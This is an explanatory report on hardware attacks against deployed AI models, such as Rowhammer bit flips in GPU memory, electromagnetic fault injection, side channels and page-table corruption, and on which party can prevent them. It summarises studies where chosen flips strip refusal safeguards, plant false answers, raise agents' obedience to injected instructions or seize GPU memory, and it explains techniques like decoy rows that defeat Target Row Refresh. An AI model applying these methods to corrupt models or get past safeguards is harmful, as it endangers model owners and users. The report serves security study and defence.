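# Hardware attacks on running AI models, and who is responsible for preventing them

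## What does checking a model file leave unprotected once the model is running?

A trained AI model consists mainly of numbers called weights, often billions of them, which determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Running the model on an input is called inference. To do this, a machine copies the weights from disk into memory, and then from memory into the circuits that multiply and add. In a hardware attack on a running model, the attacker corrupts the copy in memory, disturbs the arithmetic, or reads secrets from the machine's timing, power use or radio emissions, all without changing the file on disk.

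The established tools for protecting a model work on its file. Runtime integrity is a separate property. A model has it if the weights and computations in use are still the intended ones, and can lose it while the file stays intact.

Four parties influence whether that happens. The model supplier trains the model and releases it, either as weights to download or as a service. The hardware maker designs or sells the processor, memory or board. The host owns and operates the machines, and the deployer uses the model in its own work or product. One organisation often fills two of these roles.

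### What a signature and a secure boot prove

To sign a model, the supplier computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes. The supplier then signs the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the list and that the files still match it. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) sets out a common format in which one signed list covers the weights, the configuration and the other files. NVIDIA, the dominant maker of the graphics processors (GPUs) on which most models run, has used this format since March 2025 for every model it publishes in its catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

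According to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the industry coalition CoSAI, a valid signature means that nobody tampered with the model files between the supplier signing them and the recipient verifying them. To verify the files, the recipient recomputes their hashes from disk, ideally just before loading them into memory. This procedure does not check the copy in memory. CoSAI also notes that a signature does not guarantee that the model performs well or is robust.

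In practice the check may come earlier than that, cover less, or not happen. Some publishers sign the weights but not the accompanying templates and settings. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) exploits this gap, which signing the whole bundle would close. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) examined KServe, a widely used platform for running models on clusters of machines. When KServe downloads a model from ordinary cloud storage, it accepts whatever bytes it receives without checking them. Kliukovkin has proposed a check during the download, but it runs only once, at the start. Afterwards the files sit on a volume that other programs in the same unit may be able to change, and if only the model server restarts, it reads them again unchecked. The proposal also assumes that the machine itself is trustworthy.

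Secure boot protects the software that a machine starts with. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* describes the process on Jetson, the company's line of small computers for robots and similar devices. Code fixed in the chip at manufacture authenticates the first boot programs, using keys anchored in fuses that nobody can reset. This hardware-based chain ends at the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system. The bootloader then uses its own keys to check what it loads. On NVIDIA's computers for cars, verification ends with the operating system's kernel and its file-system image, according to *DRIVE AGX Boot Flow*. A successful secure boot is therefore good evidence that the machine started authentic code, but it doesn't show whether the numbers an application later loads into memory are authentic or what happens to them there.

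### From the disk to the answer

When a model service starts, the serving program reads the weights from the drive into host memory, the central processor's main memory. It then copies them into the GPU's memory over PCIe, the standard connection between components inside a computer. On small devices, the central processor and GPU usually share one memory, so the second copy isn't needed. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that the weights then stay in GPU memory for as long as the service runs. The GPU reads them on every pass and never modifies them.

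Some serving programs convert the weights as they load them. *FATCAT* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), a study of physical attacks on small GPU computers, describes a conversion from 16-bit numbers on disk to 8-bit numbers in memory. The program computes a quantisation scale, a number by which the GPU multiplies a whole group of the 8-bit weights before use. After this conversion, the bytes in memory differ from the signed bytes even when nothing has gone wrong, so the supplier's hash cannot be used directly to check them.

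Checking a model file does not protect the weights after they are loaded. Horvath and colleagues observe that Ollama and vLLM, two common serving programs, do not check the weights once they are in memory. A weight that changes after loading stays changed for every later prompt until somebody reloads the model.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the GPU has to read the weights again for each token. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 GB, and *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026) estimates that the GPU reads all 140 GB for every token. The GPU chip has caches, which are small stores of fast memory, but they are far too small to hold the model. The main cache on NVIDIA's H100 NVL, a data-centre GPU, holds 60 MB according to *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026), which is less than one two-thousandth of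 the model's size. The GPU must therefore keep fetching weights from memory, so an error in memory enters the computation again with each token. An error that occurs while a weight is being sent to the chip is gone at the next read, but its effect on the answer may remain.

Inside the GPU, each layer of the model multiplies its input by its weights and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The devices in FATCAT write these values to memory and then read them back, which gives an attacker two chances to target each value.

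A running model also produces data about the conversation so far. For every token it computes keys and values, which its attention mechanism uses to relate later tokens to earlier ones. The serving program stores them in the KV cache to avoid computing them again. *BOOST* (2026) gives 670 GB for the weights of DeepSeek R1, a large open model, plus 1 GB of KV cache for each user with a context of 32,000 tokens. Because the machine creates these keys and values during use, they aren't in any file, and no supplier could have signed them.

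Sharing makes the cache more exposed. Many applications put the same standing instructions before every user's request, and vLLM computes the keys and values for that shared opening once, in blocks of 16 tokens. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) reports that each block exists as a single physical copy with no integrity check. When Yamamoto and Matsuura changed one bit of a block, the error could reach every request that read it, and it persisted with repeated use. They made the change in software; nobody has yet shown a hardware attack hitting a chosen block. Their follow-up, *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026), found that the wrong answers looked like the model's ordinary mistakes, so watching the output is a poor way to detect the fault.

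The user receives the model's text over an encrypted connection, which protects the text in transit but provides no evidence of how the machine produced it. In a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, Sharif states that no production system signs individual outputs in a way that ties them to a particular model version.

### How memory holds a bit

The weights and the KV cache are nearly always stored in DRAM, and some of the attacks depend on how it works. Each DRAM cell is a tiny capacitor whose charge represents one bit. The cells form rows, and the rows form banks. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first demonstration of deliberate bit flips, which change a stored 0 to 1 or a 1 to 0, in the memory of a separate GPU card. It reports that on the A6000, a workstation GPU that clouds also rent out, a row holds 1 to 2 KB and a bank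 has roughly 16,000 to 32,000 rows. To read any part of a row, the memory controller has to activate the whole row, which copies its charge into a buffer. It must then close that row before it opens another in the same bank.

Capacitors leak charge, so the controller refreshes every row on a schedule, before the charge drains so far that a 1 reads as a 0 or the reverse. *MORDOR* (2026) gives the usual interval as 64 milliseconds for DDR4, an older type of main memory, and 32 for its successor, DDR5. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) also gives 32 milliseconds for GDDR6, the type in many workstation GPUs, although the GPUHammer team had measured about 22 on its A6000.

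A second weakness comes from packing rows close together. Reading one row slightly disturbs the charge in the rows beside it, an effect that *ColumnDisturb* (2025) calls read disturbance. Normally the next refresh repairs the loss. But a program can activate a row many times before then (up to about 500,000 on the A6000), and enough activations may flip a bit in a neighbouring row. Flipping bits this way is called Rowhammer. The rules that stop one program from writing to another's memory do not prevent it, because the attacker accesses only rows it has permission to use.

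### Faults, side channels and altered chips

Rowhammer is a form of fault injection, which means deliberately causing a hardware error to change a computation or stored data. Other forms use an electromagnetic pulse or briefly disturb the supply voltage. Faults mainly threaten correct output, but they can also threaten availability, meaning whether the service stays up. Many GPUs can store extra bits, called an error-correcting code (ECC), that let them repair one flipped bit and detect two. On the GPUs in the GPUThor study, an error that ECC detects but cannot repair stops all running programs and leaves the GPU unusable until someone resets it. Silent data corruption occurs when the hardware uses a wrong value without reporting an error.

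Side channels threaten a model's secrecy. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) defines them as unintended leakage from the physical workings of a system, as distinct from what an attacker can learn by querying it. Researchers first used them to recover cryptographic keys. On an AI chip, patterns in memory access or power use can reveal a model's structure and parts of its weights. This leakage doesn't make the answers wrong or interrupt the service, so the victim may see no sign of an attack. An attacker who can copy memory or tap a connection directly gets the same information with less guesswork.

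Altered hardware is a chip or board that someone has changed during design or manufacture to include a hidden function. Depending on the function, the hardware could falsify results, leak data or shut the device down.

Better-known attacks on AI leave the hardware working as intended. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes the main ones. Two of them use hostile inputs and leave the weights unchanged: a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to bypass its safeguards, and an evasion attack alters an image or other input so that the model misreads it. Poisoned training data produces bad weights before anyone signs them, so the signature certifies bad weights. An intruder who exploits a bug in the serving program might rewrite weights in memory, with the same result as a bit flip, but that is a software flaw, and the remedy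 is to fix the program.

A few attacks involve both the hardware and the model file. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) shows that an attacker can use the tiny numerical differences between types of chip to hide a backdoor that activates only on selected hardware. This is better classed with poisoned models, because the chips work correctly and the attack is in the model file.

### Where the attacker stands

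*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) reviews the field and concludes that physical attacks usually require either running programs on the same device or being physically close to it. A co-tenant has the first kind of access. This is another customer whose programs run on the same machine or GPU, for instance because a cloud company lets customers take turns on one card. In GPUHammer, the co-tenant needs only ordinary user privileges, but its data must be in the same memory bank as the victim's. On a machine with a single customer, an unprivileged local program can try the same attack. The local attacker in GPUThor targets the tables the GPU uses to track memory, because corrupting them can give an unprivileged program control of the whole machine.

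A dishonest host starts with far more access. Suppliers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral run models in data centres that belong to others, and Jain and colleagues stress that these suppliers control the software but not the physical servers or the wiring between them. A host, or one member of its staff, could attach a device to the PCIe link and record the weights as they pass. Hardware makers take this threat seriously. NVIDIA, for example, sells GPU protections meant to stop even infrastructure operators from reading or altering a customer's data.

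An attacker with physical access to the device needs no account on it. In FATCAT, the attacker removes the heatsink and holds a coil over the chip. The study assumes that the device boots only authenticated software, protects the weights on disk and has its debugging ports disabled. Pulses from the coil still made language models answer requests they normally refuse.

An attacker in the chip supply chain acts earliest. *HAMLOCK* (2025) considers a company that sends its model to an outside manufacturer to be built into a custom chip. The model looks clean when inspected, and the attack activates only on the manufacturer's altered hardware.

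### Who holds which role

How the four parties combine determines which of these attackers matter and who is in a position to stop them. The hardware maker is part of every arrangement but is not normally involved in daily operation. Who fills the other roles varies from one arrangement to another.

| Arrangement | Model supplier | Host | Deployer | Who can get close to the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
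| Hosted API (a model used over the internet) | The company that trained the model | The supplier, or a cloud it rents from | The customer who builds on the service | The host's staff; co-tenants if machines are shared |
| Open weights on a rented GPU | Whoever published the weights | A cloud company | The customer who rents the GPU and loads the weights | The host's staff; co-tenants if the GPU is shared |
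| Closed weights on a customer's servers | The company that trained the model and keeps its weights secret | The customer, sometimes with outside management | The customer | The customer's staff and visitors to the server room |
| Robot or other edge device | The publisher of the weights, or the device's manufacturer | The owner of the device | Usually the owner | Anyone who can stand next to it |

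A customer of a hosted API cannot see the weights or the machine, so they have no file to check. Someone who rents a GPU and loads open weights can verify the signature, but the host owns the memory that holds the weights once they are loaded. Microsoft tells its cloud customers that the division of tasks between provider and customer similarly depends on whether they buy a finished application, a platform or bare infrastructure.

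When a model with closed weights runs on a customer's premises, the usual suspicion is reversed, because the supplier has to keep the weights secret from the host. NVIDIA has announced that Google's Gemini models can run in the data centres of customers who cannot send their data out for legal or security reasons. Google Cloud says its product manages the infrastructure, so the role of host is split between the customer, who has the building, and Google, whose product runs the machines.

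The owner of a robot may be the victim or the attacker. Horvath and colleagues consider both an owner who wants to get round the model's safeguards and a third party with brief access. They concede that anyone who can download a model's weights can remove its safeguards on their own computer, without attacking the hardware. They argue that the attack matters where the weights never leave the device, or where the model controls what the device physically does.

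## How can a few flipped bits change what a model does?

A flipped bit changes one of the numbers a model computes with. In a 16-bit weight, one flip may change the value by less than a tenth of a percent, while another makes it 65,536 times larger. An attacker who can flip only a few bits therefore has to know which ones to target.

### What one flip does to a number

Language models usually store each weight in 16 bits or fewer. FP16, a common 16-bit format, works like scientific notation in base two. One bit gives the sign, five give the exponent (the power of two) and ten give the fraction (the digits after the point). The exponent bits hold the power plus 15. For 0.5, which is 2^−1, they hold 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the first of these bits produces 11110, or 30, so the weight changes from 0.5 to 2^15, or 32,768.

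BF16 also has 16 bits but uses eight of them for the exponent, so it covers a far wider range of values. The exponent bits store the power of two plus 127, so for 0.5, or 2^-1, they store 126. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128, which changes the weight to 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10^38.

INT8 stores whole numbers from −128 to 127. The top bit adds −128 when it is 1, and the other seven bits together add between 0 and 127. The number 5 is stored as 00000101, so flipping its top bit gives 5 − 128 = −123. Bit flips can't move a stored number outside the INT8 range.

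| Format | Before | Bit flipped | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 0.5 | Lowest fraction bit | 0.5005 |
| FP16 | 0.5 | Sign | −0.5 |
| FP16 | 0.5 | Top exponent bit | 32,768 |
| BF16 | 0.5 | Top exponent bit | About 1.7 × 10^38 |
| INT8 | 5 | Lowest bit | 4 |
| INT8 | 5 | Top bit | −123 |

The direction of the flip also matters. Trained weights are mostly well below 1, so their top exponent bit is 0, and flipping it to 1 makes them enormous. The same flip turns a weight between 1 and 2 into infinity or "not a number", a code for an invalid result. In a weight of 2 or more, the bit is 1, so flipping it shrinks the weight to almost zero.

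### Why most flips do little and a few are ruinous

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, used software to flip one random bit at a time in three language models with 4 to 9 billion weights, and tested the models on 13 sets of questions. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by no more than about 5 percentage points on any set.

That average combines bits with very different effects. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Microsoft's Phi model normally scored 84%. When Huang and colleagues always flipped the top exponent bit, it scored 63%. Flips in any other position left it at 80% or better. If the other fifteen positions made no difference, random flips would lower the score by an average of 1.3 points, one sixteenth of the 21-point drop. Huang and colleagues measured the same 1.3-point drop for random flips on this test. They made these flips in activations,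 but weights stored in the same format are vulnerable at the same bit.

The damage also depends on the activation that the faulty weight multiplies, because the error in the layer's output is the weight's error times that activation. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, showed how uneven the damage can be in OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights. They ran 500 trials in software, each with a random 0.03% of the bits flipped, or roughly 200,000 flips. Most trials left the model close to normal, but 26 wrecked it. In some of the wrecked models, they traced the collapse to single bits that could reproduce it alone.

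The traced bits all belonged to weights that multiply the same activation channel, number 706. Its values reached about 6, while those in the channels around it mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. The same error in a weight therefore does about 30 times as much damage on channel 706 as on its neighbours. Language models commonly have a few such outlier channels.

The effect of a wrong activation depends on the layers that follow. Normalisation layers keep activations at a manageable size, often by dividing a whole set of them by its typical magnitude (the root mean square). Small errors barely affect this division, but a huge error in one activation can shrink all the others to almost nothing. If one of 4,096 activations of size 1 becomes 2, the typical magnitude hardly changes. If it becomes 32,768, the typical magnitude rises to 512, and the division reduces the faulty activation to 64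 and the other 4,095 to about 0.002. *ReaLM* (2025) reports the same pattern in two language models. Even a few large errors did serious harm where a normalisation layer came next, while other parts of the model tolerated them.

A block is a group of layers that the model repeats a few dozen times. Huang and colleagues found that the most fragile part of a block was the down-projection, which converts a wide set of activations into a narrower one. They attribute the fragility to this narrowing, which concentrates the error. The explanation in *ReaLM* may also apply, because a normalisation layer follows soon after.

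A single flip in a quantisation scale can change many weights, because each scale applies to a whole group of them. With a scale of 0.01, the flip from 5 to −123 changes the real weight from 0.05 to −1.23, a large error but only in one weight. If the scale itself is stored in FP16 and its top exponent bit flips, the scale becomes about 655. The stored 5 then stands for about 3,277, and every other weight in the group grows by the same factor of 65,536. Liu and Chen left scales out of their experiments, but they cite recent work in which protecting the most critical weight bits failed to stop attacks on scales.

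Huang and colleagues ranked quantised integers as the format that recovers best from bit flips, followed by FP16, FP32 (the 32-bit format) and BF16, whose large exponent makes errors very large. That ranking is little guide to how a model will behave if its scales are exposed, so 8-bit models may not always deserve their reputation for toughness.

In mixture-of-experts models, a flip can be very safe or very dangerous depending on where it lands. Each layer contains many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token, so a flip in an idle expert has no effect. On ARC, a set of school science questions, random flips in the weights lowered the score of a mixture-of-experts version of Phi by 0.7 points, compared with 1.4 points for the ordinary version.

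The router, which scores the experts and picks those with the highest scores, is far more sensitive to errors. Suppose it scores four experts 2.3, 2.1, 2.0 and 0.4 and uses the top two. A flip that lowers the second score by 0.2 sends the token to the third expert instead of the second, even though no number became extreme. Huang and colleagues observed that one error in a router could severely degrade the output. Routers hold less than 0.1% of the weights, so random faults rarely hit them, but an attacker can target them.

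### How researchers find the sensitive bits

Nobody can test every bit of a model with billions of weights, so researchers estimate. They start with a loss function, which sums up the model's errors on some sample inputs in one number. The gradient of a weight is the rate at which the loss changes when that weight changes slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the change a flip would cause gives an estimate of the damage:

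estimated change in loss ≈ gradient × change in the weight

Suppose one weight has a gradient of 0.02 and a flip would change it by 1, which gives a score of 0.02. Another weight has a gradient of 0.5, but a flip would change it by only 0.01, so its score is 0.005. Flipping the bit in the first weight is more promising, even though the loss is 25 times more sensitive to the second weight. The formula is accurate only for small changes, and many flips are large, so researchers use it to draw up a shortlist and then try each candidate on their own copy of the model.

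Rakin, He and Fan published the first well-known search of this kind, the "bit-flip attack", in 2019. It finds the most damaging flip, keeps it, and repeats the search on the damaged network. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack reduced the accuracy of ResNet, an image classifier, to 0.1% on the ImageNet test, no better than guessing among the test's thousand categories. Also in 2019, Hong and colleagues published *Terminal Brain Damage*, an early study of hardware faults in classification networks. The "graceless degradation" in its subtitle refers to networks failing abruptly when one might expect them to get gradually worse.

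Many people expected language models to withstand bit flips better because they have so many more weights. An early attack that flipped only sign bits seemed to confirm this. After 500 flips, a Qwen model with 1.8 billion weights still scored 94% on SST-2, a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

### Chosen flips in language models

In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) brought the same Qwen model down to 0% with one flip. Their search ranks bits by gradient times change, but allows only flips that keep the weight between the smallest and largest weights in its layer. In a layer whose weights run from −1 to 1, this rules out the flip from 0.5 to 32,768 but allows the flip from 0.5 to −0.5. The restriction avoids crashes from infinite values and means that a check for abnormally large weights would find nothing.

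They then tested seven newer models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In BF16, one flip reduced every model to 0% on both SST-2 and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. When they allowed flips only in the 8-bit weights of quantised models, a single flip was enough in 11 of 14 tests. Guessing would earn 25% on MMLU, so a score of 0% suggests that the models had stopped giving answers in a usable form, which anyone using them would quickly notice.

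Larger models were not clearly safer. In Qwen3-14B, the largest model they tested, Guo and colleagues found 40 bits that could each ruin the model's MMLU score, after searching for about 18 minutes on one data-centre GPU. They tried only the 100 most promising candidates, so there may be many more. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the critical bits were in one down-projection near the start of the model, but the search found 18 others when they excluded it, so guarding only that part would not have been enough.

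A subtler attack changes particular answers and leaves the rest of the model working. *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) searches for suitable flips using a loss function that rewards the attacker's chosen wrong answer and a second score that penalises flips that harm unrelated tasks. Flipping 3 to 14 bits made three models give false answers to two questions, such as naming William Henry Harrison as the first president of the United States. Afterwards, the 8-bit version of Qwen3-8B still solved 81% of a set of school maths problems.

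The choice of false answer made a large difference. Harrison was a real president, and the name was already a fairly plausible answer for the model. Making Qwen3-8B answer with the unrelated names "Sakiko" and "Mount Anon" took 32 flips and did more harm to its other answers. The test covered only two questions, so it doesn't show how many of a model's facts an attacker could change this way.

Flips can also weaken a model's safeguards. In *PrisonBreak* (2024), Coalson and colleagues found that fewer than 25 chosen flips could get language models to produce harmful content they normally refuse to produce.

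*Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack meant to raise the bill of a victim who pays by the token. A model ends its answer by producing a special stop token, and the researchers found that in mixture-of-experts models a few experts are unusually active when it does so. Flipping bits in the routers can steer tokens away from those experts, so the model keeps generating text. The researchers capped answers at 1,024 tokens.

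The effect varied widely between models. In Mixtral, 111 flips (three for each of 37 experts) made answers in a news-sorting test about 26 times as long, while accuracy fell only from 84% to 80%. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 18 flips lengthened the answers even more, but accuracy fell from 81% to 38% on the same test and from 92% to 2% on SST-2. So the claim that the attack largely preserves answer quality doesn't hold for every model. The paper's headline figure, an average increase of 5,912%, comes from switching experts off by hand, without any bit flips.

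All of these searches start from the exact weights. *Invisible Hands* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack designed to work without them. The attacker knows only the target model's architecture and studies a public model with the same design. The search uses no gradients. It picks the layer that changes the spread of the activations most, finds large weights in that layer that multiply large activations, and flips their top bit. It therefore exploits the weakness that Liu and Chen traced to outlier channels. Between 1 and 24 flips reduced six models, in 8-bit or 4-bit form, to near-chance accuracy on multiple-choice tests. A single flip in the 4-bit version of Llama 2 7B cut its MMLU score from 40% to 24%.

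### Faults in agents

An agent is a language model that works in steps. At each step it calls a tool, such as an email program, reads the result and decides what to do next. A corrupted weight is used in every step, but the agent also gets chances to notice that something went wrong. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (Rubey, Coalson and colleagues, October 2026) reports on 6,814 agent runs. In more than 4,300 of them, the researchers used software to flip two random bits of one random weight, because ECC can repair a single flipped bit.

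Agents recovered from some errors. In AgentDojo, a test in which agents use tools over several turns, a fault sometimes led to a badly formed tool call. Depending on the model, the agent still finished the task correctly in 3% to 26% of those runs, for instance by noticing that nothing had happened and trying again. No agent recovered from what Rubey and colleagues call a token storm, in which the model repeats one token until it hits the length limit.

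The storms also made the agent more expensive to run. In HomeBench, a test with smart-home commands, accuracy with Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B fell from 75.6% to 71.4%, but the average output grew by half, from 1,656 tokens to 2,505. Across all three test sets, storms accounted for 96% of the extra tokens. A deployer might therefore notice the higher bill before the worse results. A few faults gave no such sign. The agent wrote fluently and made valid tool calls, but used a wrong number or sent a report to the wrong person.

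AgentDojo also tests security by measuring how often an agent obeys hostile instructions hidden in the material it reads. On average, the faults changed this rate by at most 1.6 percentage points. Rubey and colleagues then repeated all the tests with one fault that had led an agent to obey such instructions. With this fault, the agent obeyed hostile instructions in 43% of cases, up from 31%, and did its ordinary tasks as well as before. In the tests based on the chat program Slack, the rate rose from 57% to 92%. They chose this fault because it had already done harm, so the results show what one bad fault can do but not how common such faults are.

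In a third test set, which gives agents a chance to take seriously harmful actions, faults raised the rate of such actions from 33.3% to 42.2% in Qwen3.6-27B and slightly lowered it in the two other models. The rates without faults are all multiples of one eighteenth, which suggests few runs. Rubey and colleagues also call for stricter statistics to separate the effect of faults from an agent's normal variation.

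Those faults were random. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) is the first study of deliberately chosen bit flips in agents. According to Liu and Chen, their method can manipulate an agent's tool calls as well as its final answers.

### Can an attacker know the weights and hit the chosen bit?

Most of this research measures what would happen if an attacker could change certain bits. To carry out the attack, the attacker must also know enough to choose those bits and have a way to flip them in the victim's memory.

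| Study | Models (weights) | Number of flips | What the attacker knows | Where the flips took place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, SBFA | Seven (1.7 to 14 billion) | Usually 1, at most 7 | The exact weights | Software |
| Guo and colleagues, TFL | Three (8 to 14 billion) | 3 to 14, or 32 for unrelated names | The exact weights | Software, plus a Rowhammer set-up with no success rate for the models |
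| Lin and colleagues, Groundhog | Four (16 to 47 billion) | 3 per targeted expert | The exact weights | Software |
| Almalky and colleagues | Six (7 to 13 billion) | 1 to 24 | The architecture, plus a public model of the same design | Software |
| Yan and colleagues | One (1.5 billion) | 1 | The exact weights | Real memory, by their account |
| Rubey and colleagues | Three (27 to 30 billion) | 2, at random | Nothing | Software |

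An attacker can realistically know the weights of an open model, since they can download the same file as the victim. They must also know whether the victim's serving program converts the weights while loading them. If the victim has trained the model further on its own data, the public file no longer matches exactly, and for a closed model the attacker has no file to work from.

*Invisible Hands* is meant to cover attacks on models with private weights, but it gives only weak evidence that its method works on them. Almalky and colleagues showed that their search picks nearly the same weights whichever public dataset they use, and that the flips damage performance on many tasks, but they kept the model's weights the same throughout. They assert without testing it that the flips would also work on a version somebody has trained further. This is plausible, because light retraining may leave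 the outlier channels in place. The search also uses the size of each weight in the public model, so it needs a public model that closely resembles the victim's. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's model can only flip bits at random, and would on average do about as much harm as the random faults in the agent study.

Hitting a chosen bit is harder still. Rowhammer works only on memory cells that happen to be weak, and a given cell usually flips in only one direction. For TFL, Guo and colleagues tested two 4 GB modules of DDR3, an old type of main memory, in a desktop computer with a processor from 2012. About 5.5 million cells would flip, or roughly one in 12,500. About half of these flipped from 0 to 1 and the rest from 1 to 0. A chosen weight bit is unlikely to lie on a suitable cell by chance, so the attacker first has to get the operating system to place that part of the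 model on one. Each additional flip requires another suitable cell. Guo and colleagues describe such a set-up but don't report how often it succeeded against their language models, so their accuracy figures are best read as results from software.

Yan and colleagues claim a complete attack on real memory. They report that a single flip, achieved in as little as 32 seconds, cut a small DeepSeek model's accuracy from 73.5% to 0%. Their numbers are hard to reconcile with Rowhammer. They define the attack's frequency as memory accesses per unit of time and report at most 481 per second. That allows about 30 accesses in the usual 64 milliseconds between refreshes, while Rowhammer normally takes thousands. Either the figure measures something else or another mechanism changed the model. Until somebody repeats the experiment, it is weak evidence that an attacker can flip a chosen bit of a language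 model.

Lin and colleagues state that they did not flip their router bits on a live machine. They also call ECC an obstacle, though it does not stop every deliberate flip. Large language models normally run from GPU memory, so a map of the weak cells in a desktop's main memory would not help someone attack GPU memory.

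## Can one user of a shared GPU corrupt another user's model?

One user of a shared GPU can corrupt another user's model on certain cards with certain settings. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto, acting as both users of an RTX A6000, ran an ordinary user's program that flipped a bit in the other user's image classifier. The classifier then got almost every picture wrong. Attacks published in 2026 give such a program control of all the GPU's memory, and sometimes of the host computer. All the bit flips in these studies occurred in GDDR6 memory on cards from NVIDIA's Ampere generation.

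An attacker's data has to be close to the victim's in memory, and whether it can be depends on how the host divides the GPU. With time-slicing, programs take turns on the whole GPU, and each program's data can stay in memory while the others run. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service lets several users' programs run at the same time, also in shared memory. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which NVIDIA offers mainly on server GPUs, gives each customer separate memory channels. Lin and colleagues, who built GPUHammer, point out that two customers' data then never share a memory bank, so neither customer can hammer the rows next to the other's. A customer who rents a whole GPU doesn't share memory banks with other customers either.

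### How hammering gets past the memory's own defence

The Rowhammer threshold is the smallest number of times a row must be activated between refreshes to flip a bit in a nearby row. It has fallen as manufacturers have made memory cells smaller and packed them closer together. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, cites thresholds of about 139,000 for DDR3 main memory, 10,000 for DDR4 and 4,800 for LPDDR4, a low-power type. Lin and colleagues measured about 12,300 on the A6000. Hu and colleagues lowered it to about 8,500 by activating rows on both sides of the victim row instead of on only one side.

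The A6000 can activate rows in one bank about 500,000 times between refreshes, some 40 times the threshold. Reaching that rate was hard because the GPU's caches normally serve repeated reads without touching the memory, and each read that reaches memory takes about four times as long as on an ordinary processor. GPUHammer had to keep its reads out of the caches and spread them over many parallel threads.

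Memory makers also build in a defence, Target Row Refresh. A small circuit in the memory chip tracks rows that programs activate often, and the chip gives their neighbours an extra refresh before any bits flip. But the circuit has room for only a few rows. GPUHammer reports that no bits flipped when 16 or fewer different rows in a bank were accessed, but some did with 17 or more. From this it infers that the circuit tracks 16 rows per bank.

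The extra rows are decoys that fill up the tracker, so the row the attacker is using to flip bits can drop out of it. That row's neighbours then don't get their extra refresh.

Decoys also slow the attack, because every access to a decoy replaces one to the row that matters. GPUHammer accessed up to 24 rows equally often. Each row got about 16,000 activations between refreshes, not much more than the 12,300 needed to flip the weakest cells. This helps explain why the attack produced only eight bit flips across four banks. Hu and colleagues report that the hammering took roughly 30 hours.

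### One flip in another user's classifier

Eight bit flips were enough to seriously damage the victim's model. The attacker first looks for weak cells in its own share of the memory, then releases the piece that contains one and waits for the victim's program to receive it. In Lin and colleagues' test, error correction (ECC) was switched off, and both programs used a memory manager that is popular in machine learning and reassigns released memory immediately. NVIDIA's standard method waits longer, and the team did not test the attack with it.

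The team tried four of the flips on five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. Two of the flips changed the top exponent bit from 0 to 1, the most harmful change for a small weight. Each of these cut every classifier's accuracy from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1% or less. The other two flips changed fraction bits and shifted accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Only ResNet50 started at 80%, the figure news reports often cite.

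These are the most damaging results from up to 50 attempts per model for each flip. The team moved the model slightly in memory each time so that the flip hit a different weight. An attacker wouldn't need many attempts, though. With one of the flips, eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99% of the models' accuracy on average.

The attacker also didn't need to find one critical weight, unlike in the searches on language models, because many different weights would work. The damage depended on which bit of the number flipped. When the team tried models with 32-bit weights, none of its flips hit the top exponent bit, and the attack did little harm.

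Independent evidence supports the basic finding. Hu and colleagues, most of them at the University of North Carolina, ran the GPUHammer code on their own A6000 and got 11 bit flips in four memory banks. Their improved method produced 379 in the same banks. They then tested 17 A6000 cards and flipped bits on 16 of them, at rates from 233 to 4,051 flips per gigabyte.

### Corrupting the GPU's page tables

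Flipping a bit in a weight can ruin a model, but it gives the attacker little control over the result. Three attacks presented in 2026 target the GPU's page tables instead.

A program uses virtual memory addresses, and the GPU looks up each one in a page table, which lists the physical location of every block, or page, of that program's memory. This keeps programs apart, because a program cannot reach a page that its table doesn't list. NVIDIA's GPUs store the page tables in the same memory as users' data, so Rowhammer can flip bits in them too.

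Suppose an entry in the attacker's page table points to physical page 12, or 01100 in binary. If the bit worth 16 flips, the entry becomes 11100 and points to physical page 28. The attacker has arranged for page 28 to hold another of its page tables, so its program can now edit that table as if it were ordinary data. By writing any physical page number into the table, the program can read and change everything in the GPU's memory, including other users' models.

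Getting page tables within an attacker's reach is difficult because NVIDIA's driver (the software that manages the GPU) normally keeps them away from users' data. Hu and colleagues found a way to make the driver place them within reach. Only about 9% of their bit flips were usable, since a flip has to hit the right part of a page table entry. Once they had mapped a card's weak memory cells, the attack took 63 seconds on average.

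*GeForge*, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, instead attacks the page directory, which tells the GPU where to find the page tables. According to Tom's Hardware, the attack produced 202 bit flips on an A6000 and 1,171 on an RTX 3060, a consumer gaming card, so the problem isn't confined to workstation models.

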